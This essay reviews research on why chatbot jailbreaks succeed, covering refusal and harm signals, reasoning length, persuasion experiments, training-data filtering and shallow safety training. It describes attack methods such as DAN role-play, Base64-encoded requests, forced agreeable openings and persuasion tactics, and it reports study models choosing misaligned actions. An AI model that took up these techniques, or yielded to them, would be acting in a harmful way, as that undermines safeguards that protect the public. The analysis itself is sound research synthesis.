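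When the researchers ran jailbreak prompts through the models, the refusal signal fell overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds, using successful attacks on two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. DAN prompts suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal, while prompts hidden in computer code suppressed both. Prompts that another AI had reworded suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. The models complied with these prompts anyway, which is hard for any simple account to explain.

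Chua and colleagues also looked at the first 32 tokens, or pieces of words, of each answer. For DAN and the reworded prompts, the harm and refusal signals were both strong again by then, but the model had already started answering.

The narrower claim looks wrong for DAN, the press's favourite example, because the models detected the harm and complied anyway, but it looks roughly right for attacks that reword or encode the request. Outsiders could not examine the ChatGPT of 2023 in this way, so the comparison rests on later open models.

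Based on this finding, Chua and colleagues trained the models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together, both as they read the request and as they wrote the answer. Attacks then succeeded a little over a fifth as often as before. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, so tying the signals together may not account for the whole drop.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) substantially qualify all this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They repeated the comparison on 15 open models from four developers and confirmed that the harm signal at the end of the request was largely separate from each model's decision to refuse. They then tested what the signal was detecting, using 2,248 misleadingly worded requests. Some were harmful requests in disguise, and others were harmless requests with jailbreak-style wrapping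 or violent-sounding words.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harm signal. On one model it caught 75 per cent of persuasive harmful prompts, against 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. It did much worse on Mishra and colleagues' prompts. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it typically scored the harmful one higher 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A simple program that used only single words and pairs of words reached 75 per cent. Llama Guard 3 also did better than Latent Guard on all 15 models.

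One of the harmless prompts asked for four synonyms for "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 answered it, although its harm signal was high enough to set off the detector. Gemma 3, a Google model, refused and called the wording "concerning". The signal and the refusal both look like reactions to the word "murder", and the experts of 2023 could reasonably say that reacting to a word is not what they mean by understanding. The models do represent harm, and that representation affects what they do, but much of it seems to depend on wording.

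### Giving the model longer to think

Making models larger did not reliably make them harder to jailbreak, as it should have if jailbreaks worked because chatbots were not smart enough. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which models with more pretraining did worse on jailbreak tests, and another in which larger models did modestly better, though not reliably. A model's intelligence can even help the attacker. In some of the paper's own experiments, a model that did very little reasoning resisted an attack at first, probably because it could not work out what the attacker wanted.

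Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested something closer to Ceze's remark about thinking. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and varied how much the models reasoned. They did not train the models against the attacks.

In one set of tests, the prompt told the model to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker filled that passage with text such as instructions to answer 42. For an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in web pages, a form of prompt injection, followed much the same pattern. The models' resistance to 35 known jailbreaks also rose almost steadily with longer reasoning.

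Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break it at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest, so more reasoning roughly doubled the work of skilled attackers but didn't stop them. The averages for the three settings in between were all close to 16. When the researchers tried prompts that had worked at one setting on the others, 36 per cent succeeded at the lowest setting and 19 per cent at the highest.

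Extra reasoning hardly helped with ambiguous requests. An AI attacker that could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. One of its first tactics was to remove any sign of bad intent. This often left a question that the model's rules allowed it to answer, and the grader counted the answer as a success for the attacker because the information was still relevant to the original request. In another test, Zaremba and colleagues put a question about getting away with plagiarism into the past tense. The model described how people had done it, and the grader marked this as a violation, though the researchers saw nothing illegal in the answer. Longer reasoning cannot reveal an intention that is nowhere in the text, and a human expert reading the same question would have the same problem.

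The researchers found a prompt that got the models to think less, which made them easier to attack. Attacks also tended to succeed more often when a model reasoned for far longer than usual, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

Later work narrowed the finding further. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller open models, but more reasoning made the models less robust if the attacker could read it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, and against attacks that resemble their training data.

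Ceze's claim that "these models aren't thinking" is therefore partly right, in a sense Ceze probably didn't intend. On many tests, a chatbot that answers at once is easier to fool than one that first works through the request. But o1 also writes its reasoning by predicting one word after another. Next-word prediction stayed the same throughout these experiments while the attacks' success rate went from high to nearly zero, so it can't have caused the difference.

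### Tricking people and tricking chatbots

When Kevin Liu talked Bing's chatbot into revealing its instructions in February 2023, Ars Technica wrote that it was "almost as if one were trying to trick a human". The reporter asked whether the similarity was a coincidence or revealed something fundamental about reasoning in any kind of intelligence, and left the question to future researchers.

Meincke and colleagues, including Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his seven principles of persuasion, studied part of this question in 2025. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Each persuasive prompt had a matched control of similar length and tone. To test authority, for example, the user claimed that a famous AI developer had promised the chatbot would help. In the control, the promise came from someone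 who knew nothing about AI. To test commitment, the user first got the model to do something milder of the same kind. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then ran a stricter test on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. This time every request was for help making a controlled drug or, in one case, a chemical used to make such drugs. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied 35.3 per cent of the time with the control prompt and 51.3 per cent with the persuasive one. The table gives these percentages in the same order.

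| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Controlled substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is behind the request) | 31.9 → 72.4 | 4.7 → 95.2 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment (a milder request comes first) | 18.8 → 100.0 | 0.7 → 100.0 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking (praise) | 28.3 → 49.6 | 99.9 → 99.6 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity (a favour comes first) | 12.2 → 22.5 | 85.4 → 92.3 | 24 → 31 |
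| Scarcity (time is short) | 13.2 → 85.1 | 47.9 → 77.0 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof (others do it) | 90.4 → 95.8 | 1.0 → 17.5 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 2.1 → 46.5 | 29.6 → 54.2 | 23 → 45 |

The control figures for lidocaine are as striking as the effects of persuasion. GPT-4o mini answered the same question in anywhere from 0.7 to 99.9 per cent of control conversations, depending on the supposedly neutral wording around it. The model was evidently sensitive to many features of a prompt, and Cialdini's principles are only some of them. The researchers warn against using the figures to rank the principles.

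The 2026 rates don't show how often these models comply in general, because the researchers deliberately picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Persuasion increased compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. The models' reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, and one model wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". The overall effect was less than half as large as in 2025, but it is unclear how much reasoning contributed to the drop, because the researchers changed both the models and the requests and did not test the new models with reasoning switched off.

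By the time of the first study, press coverage had moved far from the claim that "these models aren't thinking". Fortune (2025) wrote that AI "seems to be just as prone to psychological tricks as humans are". The experiment could not show that, because it had no human participants. Meincke and colleagues noted that the effects were about ten times as large as is typical in experiments on people, which suggests that GPT-4o mini was much more prone to such tricks than people are.

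The likeness is probably not a coincidence. In the text that models learn from, people often defer to experts, return favours and stick to what they have already agreed to, and a model that learns to continue such text may learn to do the same. Safety training may add to this, because the people who rate answers tend to reward ones that seem polite and cooperative. Meincke and colleagues think this is the most plausible account, though they say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Orland's (2025) Ars Technica article, *These psychological tricks can get LLMs to respond to "forbidden" prompts*, covered the first study under a subheading saying that it "shows how" patterns in training data can lead to humanlike responses. But the researchers had measured only the responses. To test the cause, someone would have to train a model on text without those patterns and see whether persuasion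 still worked.

If that account is right, chatbots may respond to persuasion as people do because they learned from people, and their response would tell us little about intelligence in general. Ars Technica's question left out this possibility.

The resemblance between people and models is also patchy. Gradual escalation works on both. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies that moved step by step from innocent to harmful requests reported average success rates of 84 to 94 per cent. In the door-in-the-face technique, the persuader instead asks for something outrageous, accepts the refusal and then asks for less. A recent replication confirmed that this works on people. But in Willison's crimes game, an early refusal made ChatGPT harder to persuade, although the players went on to ask for the same thing rather than something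 smaller. The strings of characters that jailbroke several chatbots in July 2023 have no obvious human counterpart.

Liu gave Ars Technica a reason for the likeness besides imitation. A person can usually draw on many cues to decide whether a story makes sense, he said, but the model has only what the user types, so trickery could fool it even if it reasoned well. Hofling's nurses similarly had only a voice on the telephone to judge by. A hospital can have nurses call the doctor back on a known number, but a chatbot that receives only text has no equivalent check, so it cannot verify that a user who claims to be a physician is one.

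## Did jailbreaks work because of bad training data?

The persuasion experiments suggest that chatbots learn some of their weaknesses from their training text. Journalists had blamed that text since ChatGPT's first two weeks, though mostly for its bigotry. The New Statesman wrote of "inherently racist data", and Kanta Dihal, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Vock that the chatbot "reproduces texts that it has found on the internet". The Intercept wrote that "a generative AI is what it eats". In February 2023, Vice drew the same lesson from DAN. An AI ethicist in The Washington Post's story about Sydney also pointed to the online conversations that Bing's chatbot had learned from.

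The claim that jailbreaks worked because of bad training data is easier to test than the claim that chatbots lack consciousness. Developers can change the training data, retrain a model and see whether it behaves better. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with ChatGPT, but since 2025 several teams have done it with smaller models.

### Biased answers and forbidden answers

The articles tended to conflate failures that came from asking a chatbot to play a character with failures that didn't. Vock's examples included the article he got by casting ChatGPT as a racist magazine writer and a computer program that picked out good scientists by race and gender. He thought the program showed a subtler bias, but he blamed both on the training data. Vice's story about DAN cited one of Steven Piantadosi's programs, which decided who should be tortured, although Piantadosi had not used DAN or any other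 character.

In a role-play prompt like Vock's, the user asks for bigotry, which a novelist with no prejudice could also write. Vock didn't have to say that the writing should be hostile, because ChatGPT inferred that from the character. The magazine article showed that the model could imitate racist writing, but it was poor evidence of how the model would treat a Black user who wanted help with a job application.

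Piantadosi's prompts are harder to classify. ChatGPT should have refused to write a program that decides whom to torture, whatever the program contained, and in that respect it failed as a jailbroken chatbot does. But the program also singled out particular nationalities, and the obvious source of that selection is ChatGPT's training text.

Later research found bias in answers to prompts that contained nothing bigoted. Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* describes a Nature study from August 2024. The researchers took more than 2,000 tweets in African American English, converted them into Standard American English, and asked language models for adjectives describing the writer. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-3.5's adjectives for people who wrote in the dialect averaged about −1.2, but they averaged about +1.3 when the researchers asked explicitly about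 Black people. In a hypothetical murder case, the models chose the death penalty about 28 per cent of the time for a defendant who wrote in the dialect and 23 per cent for one who used Standard English. Human feedback had made the models' explicit statements much kinder but had left the hidden bias almost unchanged.

The press's explanation, bad training data, fits this case well. Nobody had tricked the models into judging people by their dialect, and their prejudice resembled one common in the society whose writing they had learned from. But this prejudice has little to do with jailbreaks, since a chatbot that nobody could jailbreak might still have it.

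Piantadosi blamed more than the data. He told The Intercept that people choose how to train these models as well as what to train them on, and that the outputs "reflect choices of those companies". Those choices include safety training.

### What remains after safety training

The explanation is partly right, because a chatbot that writes convincing hate speech with no examples in the prompt must have learned how from its training.

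Before ChatGPT, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had already linked toxic web text in training data to toxic output, some of which appeared without provocation. Further training on other text made models less toxic when they wrote unprompted, but some prompts could still elicit toxic text. This raised the question of whether a model could ever fully "forget" its training data.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an early answer using GPT-2 medium, a model far smaller than ChatGPT's. They located parameters that made the model more likely to produce insults and obscenities. They then trained it to prefer the harmless continuation in pairs where the other was toxic. On 1,199 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

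The parameters that promoted insults had hardly changed, but tiny adjustments throughout the model kept its internal state away from the region that would activate them. When the researchers enlarged that region by multiplying seven sets of parameters by ten, the score went back up to 0.458.

This fits Yacine Jernite's point in Vice about the limits of safety measures added afterwards. Lee and colleagues thought it also helped explain jailbreaks. But they undid the training by editing the model's parameters, which ChatGPT users couldn't do. Their experiment shows that the toxic material was still in the model, but not how a role-play prompt brings it out.

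### The same data behind both answers

ChatGPT had learned from the same training text when it politely refused Vock's request and when it wrote the magazine article for him. That text explains how ChatGPT could write the article, but not why it did so only after Vock reworded the request. Text about harm also helps a model refuse, since its ability to recognize harmful requests seems to build on what it learned in pretraining.

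Models can learn much of what jailbreakers asked for without the hateful or abusive text that "bad data" also suggests. A model can learn about picking locks from locksmiths and hobbyists. It can write a program for spying on mosques because it has learned to write programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of virology papers, which might make a model more useful to someone planning biological harm.

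Deleting every slur from the training text would leave all of this in place. A developer who tried to delete everything dangerous would have to decide how much chemistry and biology to give up.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all of the text. For the others, they removed documents that seemed related to biological threats. A program searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged fewer than 10 per cent of documents. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In a milder one, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last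 stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless.

The researchers tested the models on questions about dual-use biology, which experts had written as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. Many of the original multiple-choice questions were too easy to guess (always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent), so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

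The researchers then attacked the models. One attack was a version of the automated search for character strings that had made news in July 2023, and another filled the prompt with 16 worked examples. The filtered models largely withstood these attacks, especially on questions that did not let them compare possible answers. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred steps. In a companion blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the group reasoned that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help much if it has no knowledge of the dangerous subject.

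The filtered models' one large weakness was that they did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. A chatbot with a search tool could fetch such a passage itself, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could just read it. O'Brien, the lead author, later took a gloomier view in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, where he worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution and predicted that it "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

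Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared each filtered model with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing would score 25 per cent, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model scored so little above chance on the weapons questions that we can't infer much about how a filter would affect a far stronger model.

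*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering worked better as the models grew. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered one at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the compute.

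They also tested the worry that a model cannot learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training data. After some refusal training, the models trained with only medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Crude filtering of this kind can therefore make a chatbot harder to control.

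### Adding toxic text

The results were different for abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately made their training data worse by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion, to C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They trained a series of models with about a billion parameters, varying the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent. They raised the share by adding posts without removing any clean text.

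They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was an instruction to be respectful. Others trained the models further, either on examples of good answers or on pairs of better and worse ones. Another method, steering, shifts the model's internal state as it writes, much as Zhao and colleagues did with their harmfulness direction. The table gives toxicity scores on one set of test prompts, from 0 to 100 (lower is better).

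| Correction | Clean text only | 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out worse but ended up better under every correction, though only slightly in one case. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10 per cent 4chan data and then shrank. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of abuse represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. They found signs of this inside the models. Strong steering still made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model.

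The same team ran the automated jailbreak of 2023 on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded on 80 per cent with the clean model and 82 per cent with the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 and 38.5 per cent. The unsteered models had apparently had no refusal training either, so their high rates are not surprising. Still, if bad data were the main reason jailbreaks work, removing the 4chan posts should have lowered the success rate by more than two points.

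O'Brien and colleagues have a hypothesis about why filtering worked for biology but seemed not to work for abuse. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents and disappear when those documents are removed. Being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, so the tendency remains even without the worst examples. However, the experiments behind this hypothesis differ in more than subject. Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation for their refusal results. A model that has never seen medical terms only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones, whereas abuse mostly consists of familiar words in an unfamiliar context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concluded that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

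*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the training data cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. The researchers filtered the data, but much of their method taught the model about harm. They used other models to rewrite harmful web pages so that the text explained the harm, and to turn some pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They also tagged unsafe passages so that the model could learn to recognise such text and avoid it while writing. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a filtered model from this project and found that the filtered model was not consistently harder to retrain for bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, and that prompts full of examples could still break it.

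Removing unsafe training data doesn't guarantee safe output either. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, models produced some unsafe pictures even after a filter had removed every training image it judged unsafe. Further training on entirely safe pictures then raised the rate of unsafe pictures.

### Stories about AI

Sydney's outbursts prompted a more specific version of the data explanation. Roose wondered whether the chatbot was drawing on science fiction in which an AI turns on people or falls in love with them. On this view, its talk of wanting to be free came from stories about machines that want to be free.

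In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves when told it is an AI. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text after the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9 per cent of the data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

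Each model then answered thousands of questions that described a situation and offered two possible actions. In one question, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any safety training. The researchers had written their artificial documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

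| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

So text about AI does affect how a model acts when it plays an AI. The extra bad examples had a small effect, and only on the situations they covered, whereas the good examples helped in both sets. The filter also removed neutral discussion of AI, so we can't tell from the second row whether the gloomy stories in particular were to blame.

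The researchers then gave all four models the same safety training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained on good examples 9 per cent. The model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on more of the bad behaviour may have made it easier to correct, as Li and colleagues had found with 4chan.

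The evidence is limited because the models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from holding a two-hour conversation. The researchers also didn't try to jailbreak the models, so the results bear more on Sydney than on DAN. The results make Roose's guess about science fiction more plausible than it was in 2023, but the guess doesn't explain why the chatbot's answers about its rules changed during the evening, since its training text stayed the same.

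The DAN prompt described an AI that had broken free of its confines, so even a model trained without any science fiction would have got that story from the prompt.

### What cleaner data would cost

Dihal told Vock that filtering out bigoted content was possible in theory but prohibitively expensive, because people would have to do it by hand. The later projects had software do most of the reading instead. Maini and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled, then used it to filter 600 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier, which ran on the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost too much to use on the whole collection. A much smaller one did almost as well on test documents, and better when used to filter real ones.

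O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their classifier used 0.83 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. The share was higher when measured in chip-hours. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, which is about a seventh of the 20,000 or so that Tice and colleagues reported for training a model of the same size on a similar amount of text. That is a significant amount of computing but hardly prohibitive, and a developer can reuse the filtered text.

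Dihal spoke in 2022, before GPT-4 was available to label examples. Even then, people did not have to read everything to filter it, since C4 had already been filtered automatically. Her other point, that racism can take subtle forms that are hard to weed out, has held up better. The dialect bias in the Nature study could come from millions of sentences that contain nothing for a filter to flag.

A larger drawback is that filtering only helps models trained afterwards. To fix ChatGPT this way in December 2022, OpenAI would have had to repeat the pretraining, which takes far more computing than safety training. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the expense kept most academics and non-profit groups from doing this kind of research, but that the big companies "could absolutely do this". OpenAI says it filtered hazardous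 biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for the open model it released that year.

Filtering can also make a model less useful. According to the survey *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), the developers of Llama 2 chose not to remove all unsafe text because a model trained on hate speech is better at detecting it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that language models can perform best when their training data isn't filtered at all. That finding concerns the general quality of text rather than its safety, but it gives developers another reason to discard as little text as possible.

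Current practice seems to be a compromise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information before pretraining, and then doing separate safety training. It postpones filters tailored to individual harms until future models.

### Which jailbreaks cleaner data would prevent

Cleaner training data would help most against requests for specialised knowledge that appears in few documents, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If the model never learned the answer, a role-play prompt cannot bring it out. The protection weakens if the user can paste in the missing material or the chatbot can look it up. Pierguido Iezzi's question about bombs, which none of these experiments tested, may be a harder case because information about explosives is probably more widespread than information about advanced virology.

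Lock-picking is legal, useful and widely discussed, so few developers would want to remove it from training data, and the evil-confidant prompt would still work. The same is true of most insults and sexual role-play. Vock's racist article would also be hard to prevent by removing data, because a model could learn what racists believe from history books that condemn them. Removing those books too would make the model less reliable on history. ChatGPT's caution had already distorted history in the tests Lawfare published, and a model that had read nothing about Nazi beliefs would distort it more.

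Filtering the training data would not have stopped Kevin Liu from getting Bing's chatbot to reveal its instructions. The instructions were in its system prompt, so the chatbot did not need to have learned them in training.

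## Were jailbreaks programming bugs or gaps in a filter?

Much of the coverage described the rules that Liu and others got around as ordinary software. In Lawfare, Gaumond and Wittes called ChatGPT "a bunch of sophisticated lines of code" and wrote about things it was "programmed not to do". When ChatGPT became harder to manipulate overnight, they guessed that it had received "some kind of antisexist tune-up". Vock blamed "crude keyword filters" and expected OpenAI to close the loopholes he had found by "expanding its content-blocking keywords". In April 2023 OpenAI began paying outsiders to report security flaws, and Pringle (2023) described the job in Fortune as finding "serious bugs in OpenAI's large language model".

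Some of this vocabulary came from ChatGPT. When it refused Vock's plain request, it said it was not programmed to generate offensive content, and it used the word "programmed" again when it refused Vice's reporter while playing DAN. These sentences were poor evidence of how the chatbot worked, since it had learned to write them in training, like everything else it wrote. But OpenAI was explaining very little, so reporters had few better sources.

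A bug is a mistake in instructions that a programmer wrote, and a gap in a filter is something that a separate checking program fails to catch. In principle, somebody could fix either one without changing the rest of the system.

### What the filter explanation gets wrong

Vock's own tests are evidence that ChatGPT wasn't relying on a keyword filter. ChatGPT refused one of his requests and wrote an article in response to another, though both contained the word "racist". A filter that blocked that word would have stopped both.

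ChatGPT did have a separate filter, but OpenAI had built it from "GPT-based classifiers", not a list of words. Vock's article was openly hateful, so the filter either missed it or only warned him. To that extent he had found a gap in the filter, but the gap explains only why the article reached his screen. A filter that checks finished text can't explain why ChatGPT wrote the article even though it refused a similar request.

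The Washington Post came closer when it wrote that jailbreaks showed ChatGPT to be "more of a people-pleaser than a rule-follower", which suggests two aims in conflict rather than a mistake in the code. In the same article, Liu said that many AI safeguards felt "a little tacked-on to a system that fundamentally retains its hazardous capabilities". Yacine Jernite made a similar point in Vice about the limits of "post-hoc interventions".

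The Associated Press drew the clearest contrast between chatbots and ordinary software, in a story that Fortune carried in August 2023. It covered a contest at the DefCon hacker convention in Las Vegas, where about 2,200 people looked for flaws in eight language models. According to the story, conventional software follows explicit, step-by-step instructions, whereas chatbots like ChatGPT and Bard are largely the product of training on billions of pieces of data. Gary McGraw, a security specialist, warned against thinking that developers could build such systems first and then "patch them into submission".

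### Two causes in the training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the first detailed research account of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken*, published in July 2023. They proposed two causes, designed attacks to exploit each, and tried them on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main test used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming.

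"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls the first cause "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreaker can write a prompt that the chatbot can't refuse without doing badly at one of the other two.

In one attack, the prompt told the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Training discourages models from refusing instructions that are harmless on their own, as this one is. Once the model has written the phrase, pretraining makes a refusal unlikely because it would be a strange continuation. GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer to 7 of the 32 requests under this attack, compared with only 2 when the researchers changed the required phrase to "Hello!" and 1 when they asked plainly.

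Another attack banned the usual language of refusal, such as apologies, and worked on 8 requests. A reversed version that encouraged apologies worked on none. These comparisons matter because they change only one part of a prompt, which reporters' screenshots almost never did.

The DAN prompt combined the two pressures on the model, to follow instructions and to produce plausible text. It gave dense instructions for playing the character, and it asked for answers that began with the character's name. The Washington Post's term "people-pleaser" fairly described only the first pressure. Luis Ceze was referring to the second when he talked about the most likely next word.

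The second cause is that safety training doesn't cover every situation the model can handle, which Wei and colleagues called "mismatched generalization". Pretraining uses a huge variety of text, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples, mostly ordinary requests in ordinary language. A model may therefore be able to follow kinds of requests that nobody trained it to refuse.

Their example was Base64, a standard code that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had evidently learned it in pretraining. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 11 of the 32 requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 1, because it usually couldn't make sense of the code. A popular role-play prompt from the Jailbreak Chat site, however, succeeded on 31 requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 24 with GPT-4. As a model improves, some attacks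 stop working and others become possible.

Combining several methods worked far better than any simple method alone. The best combination succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 26 with Claude. For every request, at least one of the 28 attacks compared worked on each model. The researchers then tried their three best attacks on 317 requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96 per cent of these requests with GPT-4 and 99 per cent with Claude.

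Neither cause is a bug in the usual sense, because both can arise even when a model learns what its developers wanted, such as following instructions and writing fluently. Wei and colleagues argued that a larger model would not remove the conflict, because it comes from what the training rewards. InstructGPT's training method penalized the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version, so it involved some trade-off between safety and fluent continuation from the start.

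The evidence for the two causes was indirect because the researchers could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The causes can also overlap. A scene between two villains gives the model a part to play, but it is also unlike the plain requests that reviewers had rated, so researchers can't tell from a successful role-play prompt which of these mattered more. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for particular failures "insufficiently understood". Researchers continue to classify attacks by these causes, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

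### The first few words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why an agreeable opening phrase has such a strong effect, based on two open models, Llama 2 and Gemma. The developers had published versions of each model from before and after safety training, so the researchers could compare them token by token.

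The safety-trained Llama 2 began its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 per cent of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 per cent when its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for Gemma without safety training from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent.

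Even before safety training, the models could continue a refusal once it had begun, because their training text contained many refusals. Safety training could therefore work mostly by changing how answers start, and it seems to have done so. When the researchers compared the models' next-token predictions before and after safety training on the same harmful answer, the predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that. The safety-trained models almost never gave harmful answers unaided, but they continued one more than half the time when the researchers supplied its first several tokens.

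This makes it easy to get a chatbot to switch from refusing to helping, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot the same forbidden question. In 980 cases, its answer opens with a refusal and it never helps after that. In the other 20, it opens agreeably and then gives the forbidden information 90 per cent of the time, so 18 of the 1,000 people get what they asked for.

Now suppose a role-play prompt raises the number of agreeable openings to 600 in 1,000. If everything after the opening works as before, 540 people get the information. The prompt has changed only the odds on the first few words, without teaching the chatbot anything or removing any rule.

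A much smaller change can be enough if the chatbot always picks the most likely opening. If a refusal has a 51 per cent chance and an agreeable opening has 49 per cent, the chatbot refuses every time. If rewording the request shifts two percentage points from the refusal to the agreeable opening, the chatbot agrees every time and usually goes on to answer.

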